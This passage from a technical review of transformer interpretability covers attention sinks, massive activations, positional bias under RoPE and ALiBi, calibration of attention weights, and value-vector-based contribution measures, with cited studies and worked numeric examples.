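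Peng and colleagues estimate how much this matters with a simple model. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and that any two have an average dot product of $\alpha^2$. The expected squared length of a head's output at position $i$ is then

$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

For the first token, the sum and the expected squared length are both 1. If $\alpha^2$ is 0.25 and a later token spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens, the sum is 1/16 and the output's length is about 0.54. The difference in real models is smaller but in the same direction. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, without a beginning-of-sequence marker, the average length of the attention output fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.63 at the 17th and 0.59 at the 65th.

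The feed-forward parts of the first two layers turn this small difference into a large one. They detect the unmixed output and add a very long vector at the first position. This vector points in almost the same direction for every input, so later heads can learn to match that direction. Removing the marker from Llama 3.1 8B's input reduces the share of heads with a sink on the first token from 93.7% to 89.4%. From the third layer on, the share is 95.4% with the marker and 95.35% without it, so by then whatever word comes first has become a sink.

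Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, created sinks at other positions by imitating this process. When they prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it in Llama-2-7B, that token became a sink. Increasing the difference between a token's attention output and the average output also made the token a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor didn't, so a longer vector alone isn't enough. They traced the amplification to a few unusually strong neurons in a feed-forward layer. One of them, neuron 7890, responds to the first token but not to the others, and writes almost all of its output into a few coordinates of the residual stream.

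Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, ran a similar test on five models. They forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The share of heads that gave this token an average weight above 0.3 then rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama-2-7B, from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, from 0 to 51% in Qwen2-7B and from 0 to 47% in Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. They also tested rotary position embedding by rotating the first token's key as if the token were at another position. This barely changed the sink in four models and strengthened it in Mistral-7B. The test doesn't rule out every effect of the rotation, because they didn't change the queries.

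When a token attends only to itself, its attention is concentrated and its output contains only one value vector. Kiya and colleagues separated these two effects by giving models the same token 64 times. Attention could then spread over many positions, but the output was still a single value vector because all the value vectors were identical. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position developed massive activations. When the researchers put a different token in the second or third position, the massive activations and sinks appeared only before that token, where the output was still unmixed. This points to the unmixed output as the cause. The effect was consistent in three of the five models and less reliable in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B.

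*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that the first attention layer distinguishes the first token from later ones, and that a small set of neurons then gives the first token a long vector. The same neurons respond to long runs of a repeated word. Disabling these neurons greatly shortened the repeated tokens' vectors.

Mistral-7B is the exception in most of these experiments. Only 1.9% of its heads have a sink on the first token without the marker, compared with 87% with it. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training, in which Mistral's tokens attend only to a sliding window of recent text. In long documents the start soon drops out of view, so they argue that the model never learns to use the position itself as a sink and relies on the marker's learned vector instead. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the marker with the 16th token,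 64% of Mistral's heads had a sink at the marker's new position and only 17% at the start. In Llama-2-7B, 76% had a sink at the marker and 92% at the ordinary word that now came first. Llama's attention map would therefore show two strongly weighted tokens, one of them a word that became a sink only because it came first.

### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Sinks and massive activations usually appear together. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer of each model they studied (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). In that layer, the normalization step before the feed-forward part rescales each vector and multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor, which amplifies the first token more than the others. The feed-forward part then makes a few of the first token's coordinates enormous. The residual stream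 carries these coordinates into the following layers, and the sink appears in the next one.

Large coordinates still matter after the model normalizes each vector to compute queries and keys, because normalization removes only the vector's overall size. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the rest are around 1, the rescaled vector points almost entirely along that coordinate, whatever the other values are. Massive activations therefore make the first token's key nearly identical for every input, so the heads can learn queries that match it.

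The order of events suggests that massive activations cause the sink, but doesn't prove it. Li Hengyu, in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), tested this by clamping three massive-activation coordinates in Llama-3-8B so they couldn't take their usual extreme values. The sink disappeared, so in this model it depends on massive activations.

According to the same study, GPT-2 and Pythia, which use an older type of normalization, produce the sink elsewhere. The GPT-2 interventions partly support this. Cutting three massive activations off from the keys lowered the weight on the first position from 0.563 to 0.367, which still left a strong sink. When Shi and colleagues masked coordinates that the normalization step amplifies most, sinks also weakened but didn't vanish. Accuracy improved slightly on most benchmarks, for example from 86.7% to 87.5%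 on a set of science questions, so full-strength sinks didn't seem necessary.

Massive activations aren't enough to produce a sink either. When Kiya and colleagues repeated one token 64 times, all 64 positions had massive activations and attention spread out among them. A feature that every token shares can't distinguish one from the others. In the Llama models, a sink seems to form only when a token with massive activations is among tokens without them.

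Image models have a similar mechanism. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that create the long patch vectors Darcet and colleagues found. But an image model has no causal mask, so no patch has to attend only to itself. Its neurons must detect something else, probably the redundancy of plain background. In DINOv2, the long vectors appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

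### Is softmax the root cause?

Xiao, Gu and their colleagues attribute attention sinks at least partly to softmax, which makes the weights add up to a fixed total. Ran-Milo's proof that some tasks require a sink supports this view. An experiment by Gu and colleagues also supports it. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that computes each weight separately, with no fixed total, and models with up to 1 billion parameters formed no sinks.

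Li, Jiang and their co-authors look for the root cause in the token vectors, and they interpret the sigmoid result differently. They argue that without a fixed total, the outputs at later positions are no longer averages, so the first token no longer stands out. Removing the sum-to-one rule therefore removes both proposed causes. To separate them, they kept softmax but normalized each head's output so that outputs at all positions had a similar size. The sinks largely disappeared during training, even though the weights still added to 1.

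This experiment has the same weakness as evidence against softmax as the cause, because normalizing a head's output also prevents the head from adding almost nothing. If a head put all its weight on a token with a tiny value vector, normalization would scale its output back up to the standard size. The sink would no longer work as a no-op, so training would not favor one. The experiment is therefore compatible with both explanations.

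BERT is better evidence because it forms sinks on the separators even though it has no causal mask to keep any token from mixing with others. Whatever makes the first token distinctive in Llama can't explain that. BERT and the image models do use softmax, but softmax treats all tokens alike, so it can't explain why the sink falls on a separator in one model and on the first word in another.

The two explanations are therefore more compatible than they seem. Softmax makes a head put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful, and training directs that attention to a token that is reliably present and easy to recognize. In BERT this is a separator, in Mistral the beginning-of-sequence marker, and in Llama whichever token comes first. But softmax's fixed total may not be the only reason. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model whose softmax let heads attend to nothing. The model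 still predicted text better with several of the first tokens in memory than with only one, with a perplexity of about 18.0 instead of 19.9.

Some researchers connect sinks with collapsed representations, in which the vectors of different tokens become too similar for later layers to tell apart, but they disagree about what causes what. Li, Jiang and colleagues list collapse among the problems sinks lead to. Shi and colleagues describe a theory by Queipo de Llano and colleagues in which massive activations cause both sinks and "compression valleys", middle layers where the vectors as a group become unusually compressed. A third view is that sinks form because they prevent collapse.

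### A brake on mixing

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attention sinks at the first token limit how much information heads mix between tokens. A large model has dozens of layers with many heads each, and if every head mixed freely, the tokens' vectors would become more and more alike. A head that attends to the first token instead leaves the current token's vector almost unchanged, because the first token's value vector is so short.

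This argument depends on the first token's value vector being short. Judged by the weights alone, a sink looks like extreme mixing, because hundreds of tokens appear to copy from the same source. If that value vector had an ordinary length, those tokens would all receive the same update and become more alike, which the sink is supposed to prevent.

Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Google's Gemma 7B and measured how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors. It spread further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence marker, which also removed most of the sink. We would expect this if the sink acts as a brake on mixing, but Gemma was always trained with the marker, so removing it may have disrupted the model in other ways. Barbero's team also found stronger sinks in models trained on longer contexts, where each token has more to mix with. A head with nothing to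 add would need a sink at any context length, so this result gives some support to the brake explanation in particular.

The clearest example is the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, whose behavior Ran-Milo's task imitates. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it and adds a sizeable update. Otherwise it attends to the start-of-sequence marker and adds almost nothing. The weight can be close to 1 in either case, so a large weight on the marker shows only that the previous token was not an apostrophe.

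Induction heads switch in the same way. They continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to the token that followed it. Li Hengyu measured three such heads in GPT-2 and found that they put 79% to 97% of their attention on the beginning-of-sequence marker when processing ordinary text. When the input was a random sequence followed by an exact copy, induction heads kept attending to the marker during the original sequence. During the copy, they put 84% to 93% of their attention on the tokens that the induction pattern predicts. Someone who saw only the attention maps for ordinary text would conclude that these heads do nothing.

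## How much of a weight comes from a token's position?

A token can become an attention sink because it comes first in the text, but position affects the weights of all the other tokens too. If the same word occurs twice, a head may give one several times the weight of the other because it is closer to the query. The size of this effect depends mostly on the positional encoding and on what the head has learned to do.

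### Adding position to the score

GPT-2 and BERT add a learned vector $p_j$ to the token at position $j$. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, split the resulting score into four parts. If $c_j$ is the vector for the token's content, the dot product of a query and a key is

$$(W_Q c_i)\cdot(W_K c_j) + (W_Q c_i)\cdot(W_K p_j) + (W_Q p_i)\cdot(W_K c_j) + (W_Q p_i)\cdot(W_K p_j)$$

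The first part depends only on content, and the last part depends only on position. Training sets each $p_j$ separately, so the last part can favor any position, near or far. The split is exact only in the first layer, since later layers mix content and position in the same vectors.

Other models change the score directly instead of the token vectors. Google's T5 adds a learned number for each distance between two tokens. The ALiBi method subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance, so the score becomes $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k} - m(i-j)$, where $m$ is a fixed slope. Softmax turns this subtraction into a multiplication by $e^{-m(i-j)}$. With a slope of 0.5, a token ten positions back gets 0.7% of the weight that the current token gets for the same content score.

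Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, write attention of this kind as

$$a_{ij} \propto \pi_{ij}\, e^{s_{ij}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score from content alone, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the weight that position $j$ would get if all the content scores were equal. With ALiBi, anyone can calculate $\pi_{ij}$ from the slope and divide it out. This doesn't work with rotary position embedding (RoPE), because it builds position into the dot product of query and key.

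### Identical tokens with unequal weights

RoPE treats each pair of coordinates in a query or key as an arrow in a plane and turns pair $r$ by $\omega_r$ radians for every step along the text. The score is then a sum of cosines:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{r=1}^{d_k/2} \|q_{i,r}\|\,\|k_{j,r}\| \cos\big((i-j)\,\omega_r + \varphi_r\big), \qquad \omega_r = 10000^{-2(r-1)/d_k}$$

The lengths of the two arrows are $\|q_{i,r}\|$ and $\|k_{j,r}\|$, and $\varphi_r$ is the angle between them before rotation. In a head with 64 coordinates, the fastest pair completes a full turn every 6.3 tokens, while the slowest takes about 47,000.

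In a simple example, a head has a single pair of dimensions that turns by 0.5 radians per token. Four identical tokens are at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the query. The query and key arrows point the same way before turning, and their lengths make the score 4 times the cosine of the angle between them.

| Distance | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 cos 0 = 4.00 | 56% |
| 1 | 4 cos 0.5 = 3.51 | 34% |
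| 2 | 4 cos 1 = 2.16 | 9% |
| 3 | 4 cos 1.5 = 0.28 | 1% |

Without the rotation, each token would get 25% of the weight. The unevenness also depends on the scale, and at a scale of 2 the weights would be 43%, 33%, 17% and 7%. Litman and Guo criticize RoPE for this dependence, because a head can strengthen a positional preference only by lengthening the vectors that also carry content.

RoPE doesn't have to favor the nearest token. If the arrows start out 1 radian apart in the right direction, the token at distance 2 gets the largest weight, 42%. A single pair's score also doesn't decline steadily over a longer text. At distance 13, the pair in the table has turned just over a full circle, and the score is back up to 3.91. To favor only one distance, a head needs several pairs that turn at different speeds.

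Without a positional encoding, $n$ identical tokens would each get a weight of exactly $1/n$. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, prove that any working RoPE head gives identical tokens uneven weights. When the tokens are identical, the score depends only on distance and is a sum of waves with different frequencies, one for each pair of coordinates. This sum can be the same at every distance from 0 to $d_k$ only if every wave has zero height. That would require the query or the key to be zero in every pair, so the head's scores would always be zero. In any other head with 64 coordinates, the weights must become uneven by the 65th token at the latest.

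These uneven weights don't affect the head's output. The four tokens in the table have the same value vector, so any weights that add up to 1 give the same average. An attention map would still show one token with 56% and another with 1%.

Tokens in real text differ, so Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, average the RoPE score at each distance over the content of the tokens, so that any remaining preference is due to distance. They prove that very near tokens have a higher average score than very distant ones if queries and keys tend to point in similar directions. This condition held for all 1,000 pairs of positions they sampled in a trained 7-billion-parameter model. However, the theorem covers only extreme distances, so it doesn't show how strong the preference is within an ordinary prompt. With the base of 500,000 that they used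 in training (instead of the 10,000 in the formula), it compares tokens at most three positions back with tokens at least 500,000 positions back.

### Early tokens gain influence with depth

The causal mask has the opposite effect, which no single attention map shows. Suppose that every token in a three-token text divides its attention evenly among itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, the third token draws a third of its new vector from each token. In the second layer, it again draws a third from each position, but the first token now makes up half of the vector at position 2 and a third of the vector at position 3. The first token's share of the third token's vector therefore rises to 61%, and a third layer raises it to 79%. In all three attention maps, the third token's attention is still split equally.

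In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that in a stack of causal attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. They assume that the query and key matrices stay within a fixed size. Limiting each token to a window of recent text slows the process but doesn't stop it.

A distance penalty works against this drift. According to their formula for ALiBi, a token's accumulated influence after $t$ layers peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With a slope of $m = 0.5$, the peak is about 9 tokens back after 6 layers and 37 tokens back after 24, even though each layer favors the nearest tokens. RoPE also works against the mask, though its slowest-rotating pairs favor near tokens much less strongly than ALiBi does.

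Wu and colleagues tested this on small attention-only networks with one head per layer. The networks had to find the item in a list of eight that matched a query and report its label. Even when the training data had no positional pattern, deeper networks were more biased toward early items, whichever positional encoding they used. ALiBi and RoPE both shifted the bias toward recent items, and ALiBi's effect was stronger.

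The theory leaves out residual connections. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes them and finds that the first token doesn't inevitably dominate. Instead, influence is often U-shaped, greatest at the beginning and end of the text. The study's version of attention rollout estimates how much each layer's residual connection carries over. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, it matched the measured influence of input tokens with about 85% less error than versions that ignored the residual connection or, like Abnar and Zuidema's, gave it a fixed share.

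Researchers disagree about how much of the U shape comes from training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was lowest for items in the middle only when the training data favored the first and last items. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a positional bias for transformers with random weights, before any training. Both could contribute, since training could strengthen a bias the architecture already has.

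### One head may do most of the positional work

Position affects some heads more than others. Gu, Chen and colleagues trained six-layer models to output the distance between two marked words, then disabled one head at a time. In the RoPE model, disabling one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while disabling any other head made almost no difference. Models that used RoPE in only one or two heads did nearly as well as models that used it in every head.

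The researchers argue that this concentration is inherent in RoPE. In their analysis, a head that becomes slightly better than others at detecting distance receives a stronger training signal, which increases its lead. When they also added position vectors to the input, distance detection spread out in the first layer but became concentrated again in deeper ones. The concentration didn't appear when a RoPE model had to count words regardless of their positions.

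It also didn't appear in a model without positional encoding, but that comparison is uninformative because the model scored only 3.5% on the distance task and had no positional skill to concentrate. The distance task is also artificial, whereas a language model uses position for many purposes and may well need more than one such head.

There is some evidence that attention heads in larger models specialize. Gelberg and colleagues summarize earlier research showing that heads with positional patterns, such as attending to the previous token, mainly use RoPE's fast-turning pairs, while heads that match content mainly use the slow ones. They illustrated this with a common technique for handling longer texts, which slows the slow pairs further and leaves the fast ones almost unchanged. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a positional head's average weights stayed much the same. In a content-matching head, attention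 shifted between the tokens around a fact planted far back in the text, even though the words were the same. So weights in a content-matching head can still depend on position, especially over long distances.

### Subtracting the weight of an irrelevant document

To measure how much of a weight comes from position, researchers can put irrelevant content in that position and record how much attention it gets. Calibration removes this baseline from the weight that real content gets in the same position. Suppose only the token at distance 2 in the four-token example is relevant, and its content raises its score by 1. The weights become 48%, 30%, 21% and 1%, so the nearest token still has the largest. But compared with the baseline of 56%, 34%, 9% and 1%, the relevant token has gained 12 percentage points and the others have lost weight.

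In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) measured attention in Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, as it answered questions from a set of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. Averaged over all layers and heads, attention was highest for the documents at the beginning and end, even after the researchers shuffled the order. They then placed the same dummy document in each position and subtracted the attention it received from the attention the real document received there.

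When the right document was in the middle of 20, raw attention ranked it in the top three for only 20.5% of questions, compared with 15% expected by chance. Calibrated attention raised the figure to 68.3%, while asking the model directly whether each document was relevant reached 40.1%. With 10 documents, calibration raised the figure from 36.4% to 74.3%. The raw weights therefore contained information about relevance, but the effect of position almost completely hid it.

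Subtracting the baseline assumes that relevance and position contribute separately to attention. Hsieh and colleagues checked whether a document that got more attention than another in one position also got more in a different position. It did in 72% of cases, so the assumption is only an approximation. Dividing by the baseline would be exact for a single head whose score is the sum of a position term and a content term. For the averages over many heads that Hsieh and colleagues used, a model based on division fit about as well as one based on subtraction.

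They also used the calibrated values to redistribute the model's attention while it answered. When the right document was in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. The method is slow because it needs an extra run of the model for each position.

Later methods use other baselines, which remove different effects from the weights. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) keeps the documents and replaces the question with "N/A". This baseline includes both the effect of position and the attention that punctuation receives in any context, and it adds only about 30% to the running time. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) applies content-free calibration to the model's output probabilities instead of its attention. On two search benchmarks, this raised the ranking scores of a 0.6-billion-parameter model by more than 10 points out of 100.

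Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Attention Divergence*, tested a model that had to choose which of four similar images matched a caption. To correct for position, they took five examples, rotated the images so that the correct one appeared in every position, and averaged the attention each position got. The model's own answers were right 49.6% of the time. Choosing the image with the most attention was right 42.4% of the time, but first dividing each image's attention by the average for its position raised this to 64.4%.

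Calibration made attention a better guide to the right answer, but calibrated attention can thus be more accurate than the model, which makes it a doubtful explanation of the model's answers. In a forgery-detection test, choosing the image with the most calibrated attention was correct 86% of the time, while the model was correct only 35% of the time. In most cases, then, the image with the most calibrated attention must have been one the model didn't choose.

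Some methods skip the baseline and force attention to be even. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) does this for models that compress a document into a single vector for search. It divides the document into blocks and gives each block the same total attention from the token that produces the vector. In *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026), Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues found that this can overcorrect. In one model, evening out attention in the last half of the layers raised the search score for information near the end of a passage from 72.2 to 74.2, but lowered it for information near the beginning from 87.2 to 79.4.

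Part of the loss came from disturbing an attention sink. In some layers of that model, the token that produces the vector gives 83% to 89% of its attention to itself. The original method cuts this to the same share as any other block, which can multiply the weights on the rest of the document by more than five. When Michail and colleagues left the token's attention to itself unchanged, the scores were 82.9 for the beginning and 76.9 for the end. They reduced the loss at the beginning further by going only halfway toward even attention.

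Calibration doesn't always work in practice either. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) estimates the positional bias from the prompt itself, without a dummy document, but reports that correcting for it wasn't enough to sort documents by attention in a single pass.

### When position is the information

The main objection to treating the effect of position as an error is that position often matters. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but differ in meaning because of their order. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for the beginning and end of a text may suit some tasks. In a system that recommends products, recent purchases may be the best guide to the next one. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, show mathematically that stronger positional encoding can shift such a system toward recent history, which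 makes it more responsive but potentially less stable.

Heads that attend to the previous token are the clearest case of attention weight that comes from position. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads depend on them. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before it. The induction head uses that record to find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

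Calibration would make a previous-token head look useless, even if the model relies on it. In an invented example, a sentiment classifier reads "not good", and at "good" the head gives "not" a weight of 0.95. It would give any other word in that position, such as "very", 0.95 too, so the calibrated weight is zero. Yet the head may carry the negation to "good", and disabling it could flip the prediction. The weight of 0.95 correctly shows where the head gets its information, but not that the weight depends on the word's meaning.

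A model may still have more positional preference than it needs. Gelberg and colleagues trained a language model with RoPE on 14 billion tokens, then removed RoPE completely and trained the model on another 2 billion. It then predicted text as well as a model that had kept RoPE throughout. A model trained without RoPE from the start did worse. RoPE's preferences helped the model learn, but it could later do without them. The causal mask still gave it some information about word order.

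Whether a positional weight is an artifact depends on whether order matters to the task. Shuffling 20 search results doesn't change which one answers the question, so extra attention to whichever comes first is an artifact. But word order can change a sentence's meaning, so a head that tracks it can carry information the task needs. Moving the content shows whether a weight follows the position or the word, but only disabling the head or changing its weights shows whether the model uses the head's output. Gu, Chen and colleagues' model did use its first-layer head, since without that head the model could no longer judge distances reliably.

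## How much does a heavily attended token contribute?

A token with an attention weight of 0.9 can contribute less to a head's output than a token with a weight of 0.1, because value vectors differ in length and direction. Researchers can calculate each token's contribution because the output is a sum with one term per token.

### One term for each token

Multiplying each value vector by the output matrix $W_O$ before adding them up, instead of afterwards, gives the same answer. The head's update to the residual stream at position $i$ is therefore

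$$y_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad u_j = W_O v_j$$

The transformed value vector $u_j$ is what the head would add if it gave token $j$ all its attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define a token's contribution as the part of its term that points in the direction of the update, divided by the update's length:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{y_i \cdot a_{ij} u_j}{\|y_i\|^2} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\|u_j\|}{\|y_i\|} \times \cos(y_i, u_j)$$

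The contributions to one update add up to 1, as attention weights do, but a contribution can also be negative or greater than 1.

Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.9 and a content word a weight of 0.1. The sink's transformed value vector is (−0.2, 0.1) and the word's is (4, 1). Multiplying each vector by its weight gives (−0.18, 0.09) for the sink and (0.40, 0.10) for the word, which add up to an update of (0.22, 0.19).

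| | Sink | Content word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Length relative to the update | 0.77 | 14.18 |
| Cosine with the update | −0.38 | 0.89 |
| Contribution | −27% | 127% |

The word's contribution is larger than the whole update because the sink cancels part of it. If the sink's vector were zero, the update would have length 0.41 instead of 0.29.

The sink has a much larger effect by reducing the word's weight. If the head could attend only to the word, the update would be (4, 1), about 14 times its actual length. A token's contribution measures what it adds to the sum, so it leaves out this effect on the other token's weight.

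### The short vectors behind BERT's separators

Clark and colleagues suspected that BERT's heads attend to separators as a no-op, but they had only indirect evidence from gradients. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on the same Wikipedia passages by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector. The classification token, separators, commas and full stops had large weights, but the products were generally small.

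For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. A separator can therefore receive most of a BERT head's attention while contributing very little to its output, as the no-op explanation predicts.

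Common words also tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector. Frequency had almost no relationship with attention weight (0.06). In BERT, "the" may therefore get as much attention as a rare noun but contribute less.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match English words with German ones. Choosing the German word with the largest product of attention weight and vector length gave more accurate matches than choosing the one with the largest attention weight.

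However, the length of a token's term doesn't show whether the term supports the update or works against it. In the worked example, the sink's term reduces the update. But its length is 0.20 and the word's is 0.41, so by length alone the sink would seem to supply a third of the total.

### Weights that cannot affect the output

In a long text, many different sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Later computation receives only the head's output, so it cannot depend on which set of weights the head used.

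Brunner and colleagues prove that different attention weights can give the same output whenever the number of tokens exceeds the number of coordinates in a value vector by at least two. BERT's value vectors have 64 coordinates. In a text of 128 tokens, at least 64 of the value vectors are therefore combinations of the others, and a head's weights could change in at least 63 independent ways without changing the head's output or the sum of the weights. Softmax makes every weight positive, so small enough changes never make one negative.

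They propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect. If $V$ is the matrix with one value vector per row, this part is the projection of the attention weights onto the vectors $z$ for which $zV = 0$. The remainder is called effective attention. Both sets of weights give the three tokens above the same effective attention: 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. Effective weights don't have to add up to 1, and some can be negative.

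A token whose value vector is exactly zero always has an effective weight of zero. When Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for BERT, the peak on separators in the middle layers and the peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12 both disappeared.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison on BERT models trained for five classification and sentence-comparison tasks. They used an automatic classifier to sort attention maps by visual pattern. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, 27.9% of ordinary maps but only 11.5% of effective maps showed mainly vertical stripes, which usually come from attention to special tokens. Tokens attended mostly within their own sentence in 4.5% of ordinary maps and 32.6% of effective maps. In the last layer, the classification token's effective attention shifted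 from separators and punctuation to nouns, pronouns and verbs in every task except sentiment classification.

The classification token kept most of its weight in these tests, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that it contributed little. The results may differ because Kobayashi's team studied BERT before it was trained on any particular task, and Sun and Marasović link the token to task training.

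Effective attention has two drawbacks as an explanation. It removes only weight that has no effect at all, so in a text of fewer than 64 tokens it is usually identical to ordinary attention. A separator with a tiny value vector would keep its full weight in such a text. The effective weights also don't measure contributions. In the three-token example with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the third token has the largest effective weight, but it supplies 30% of the output while the second supplies 60%.

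### Testing contributions by removing value vectors

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contributions identify the tokens that a model needs, using four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B). For each head, they averaged the size of a token's contributions to its own position and all later ones, ignoring sign. They measured contributions against the combined output of all the heads in the layer, so heads that add little to the residual stream count for little.

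They then adapted the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests by setting the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measuring the change in perplexity. They ranked tokens by contribution, by attention weight alone, by weight multiplied by vector length, and by that product divided by the length of the layer's output. Ranking by contribution worked best on mathematics problems and educational web pages, and ranking by weight alone generally worked worst. Adding direction improved the ranking more than adding length had.

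The researchers excluded attention sinks from these tests, identifying them by their similarity to the beginning-of-sequence marker. In a separate test that included sinks, removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as the most important tokens. But by the standard of comprehensiveness, the collapse supports the ranking, because it shows that the models needed those tokens.

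Part of the collapse may come from the test itself. Setting the first token's value vector to zero in every layer also removes the unmixed output that models like Llama use to identify that token, and this could prevent the sink from forming.

Qwen3-8B has the opposite problem. Most of the measures ranked some of its several sinks as unimportant, and removing the lowest-ranked tokens therefore damaged the model early, so a model may still need a token that contributes little.

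### How much the weight explains

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also measured how well the attention weight predicts a token's contribution in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how much of the variation in contributions different combinations of factors explain. All three factors together would explain 100% by definition.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 0.079 | 0.449 |
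| Weight and relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length and cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For the first token, the weight explains only about 8% of the variation, so whether a head gave it 0.9 or 0.5 is a poor guide to what it added. For other tokens, the weight explains 45%, and adding the cosine raises this to 83%. The results on mathematics problems were almost the same.

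On average, the first token in Llama-3.1-8B got 71% of the attention but contributed 14% of the layer's output. The paper lists identical figures for a model with 3 billion parameters, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the first token got 63% of the attention and contributed 24%. Negative contributions lower the average contribution, so the first token can matter more at individual positions than these averages suggest.

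A short value vector doesn't always make a sink negligible. If a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector one-fifth of the usual length, the product of its weight and length is 0.18. If a hundred other tokens with vectors of the usual length share the remaining 0.1 equally, each has a product of 0.001. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% of the usual length in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Yet in about 60% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% in Gemma-7B, the first token had the largest product more often than any other token. In Llama-2-7B, about 70% of heads had no such dominant token.

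All these measures describe the output of a head or layer, not the model's final answer, and later layers may respond to only part of an update. In the worked example, the sink contributes −27% of the whole update but 0.09 of the 0.19 in the second coordinate. If a later layer used only that coordinate, 47% of what it received from the update would come from the sink.

### Sinks that add nothing and sinks that broadcast

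*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map. No-op sinks have value vectors close to zero. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so every token that attends to it receives the same substantial update.

The researchers derive a limit on how long a no-op sink's vector can be. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ and its output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens share a weight of at most $\varepsilon$, so they can cancel only a small part of the sink's term. If no value vector is longer than $v_{\max}$, the sink's vector satisfies

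$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon\, v_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the sink has a weight of 0.95, the output is no longer than 0.1, and the other vectors are no longer than 1, then the sink's vector can be at most 0.16 long.

If every token puts nearly all its attention on a broadcast sink, by contrast, the updates are all multiples of one vector. Stacked into a matrix, they have a rank of about 1, meaning that a single direction accounts for almost all of the variation. The researchers confirmed this in a small two-layer model that had to add a transformed copy of one token to every position. The model learned to do this with a sink in its first layer, whose value vector was about as long as those of other tokens.

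Adding the same vector to every token doesn't change the differences between them, so a broadcast sink doesn't necessarily make tokens harder to tell apart, though it can make their vectors point in more similar directions.

The researchers then measured vector length and rank for the sinks in the largest version of DINOv2 and found two separate groups. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, many had vectors of ordinary length and produced updates with a rank of about 1.

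To check that the two groups worked differently, the researchers changed the sinks' value vectors or removed the attention the sinks received, then measured the effect on the patches' final vectors.

| Change | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
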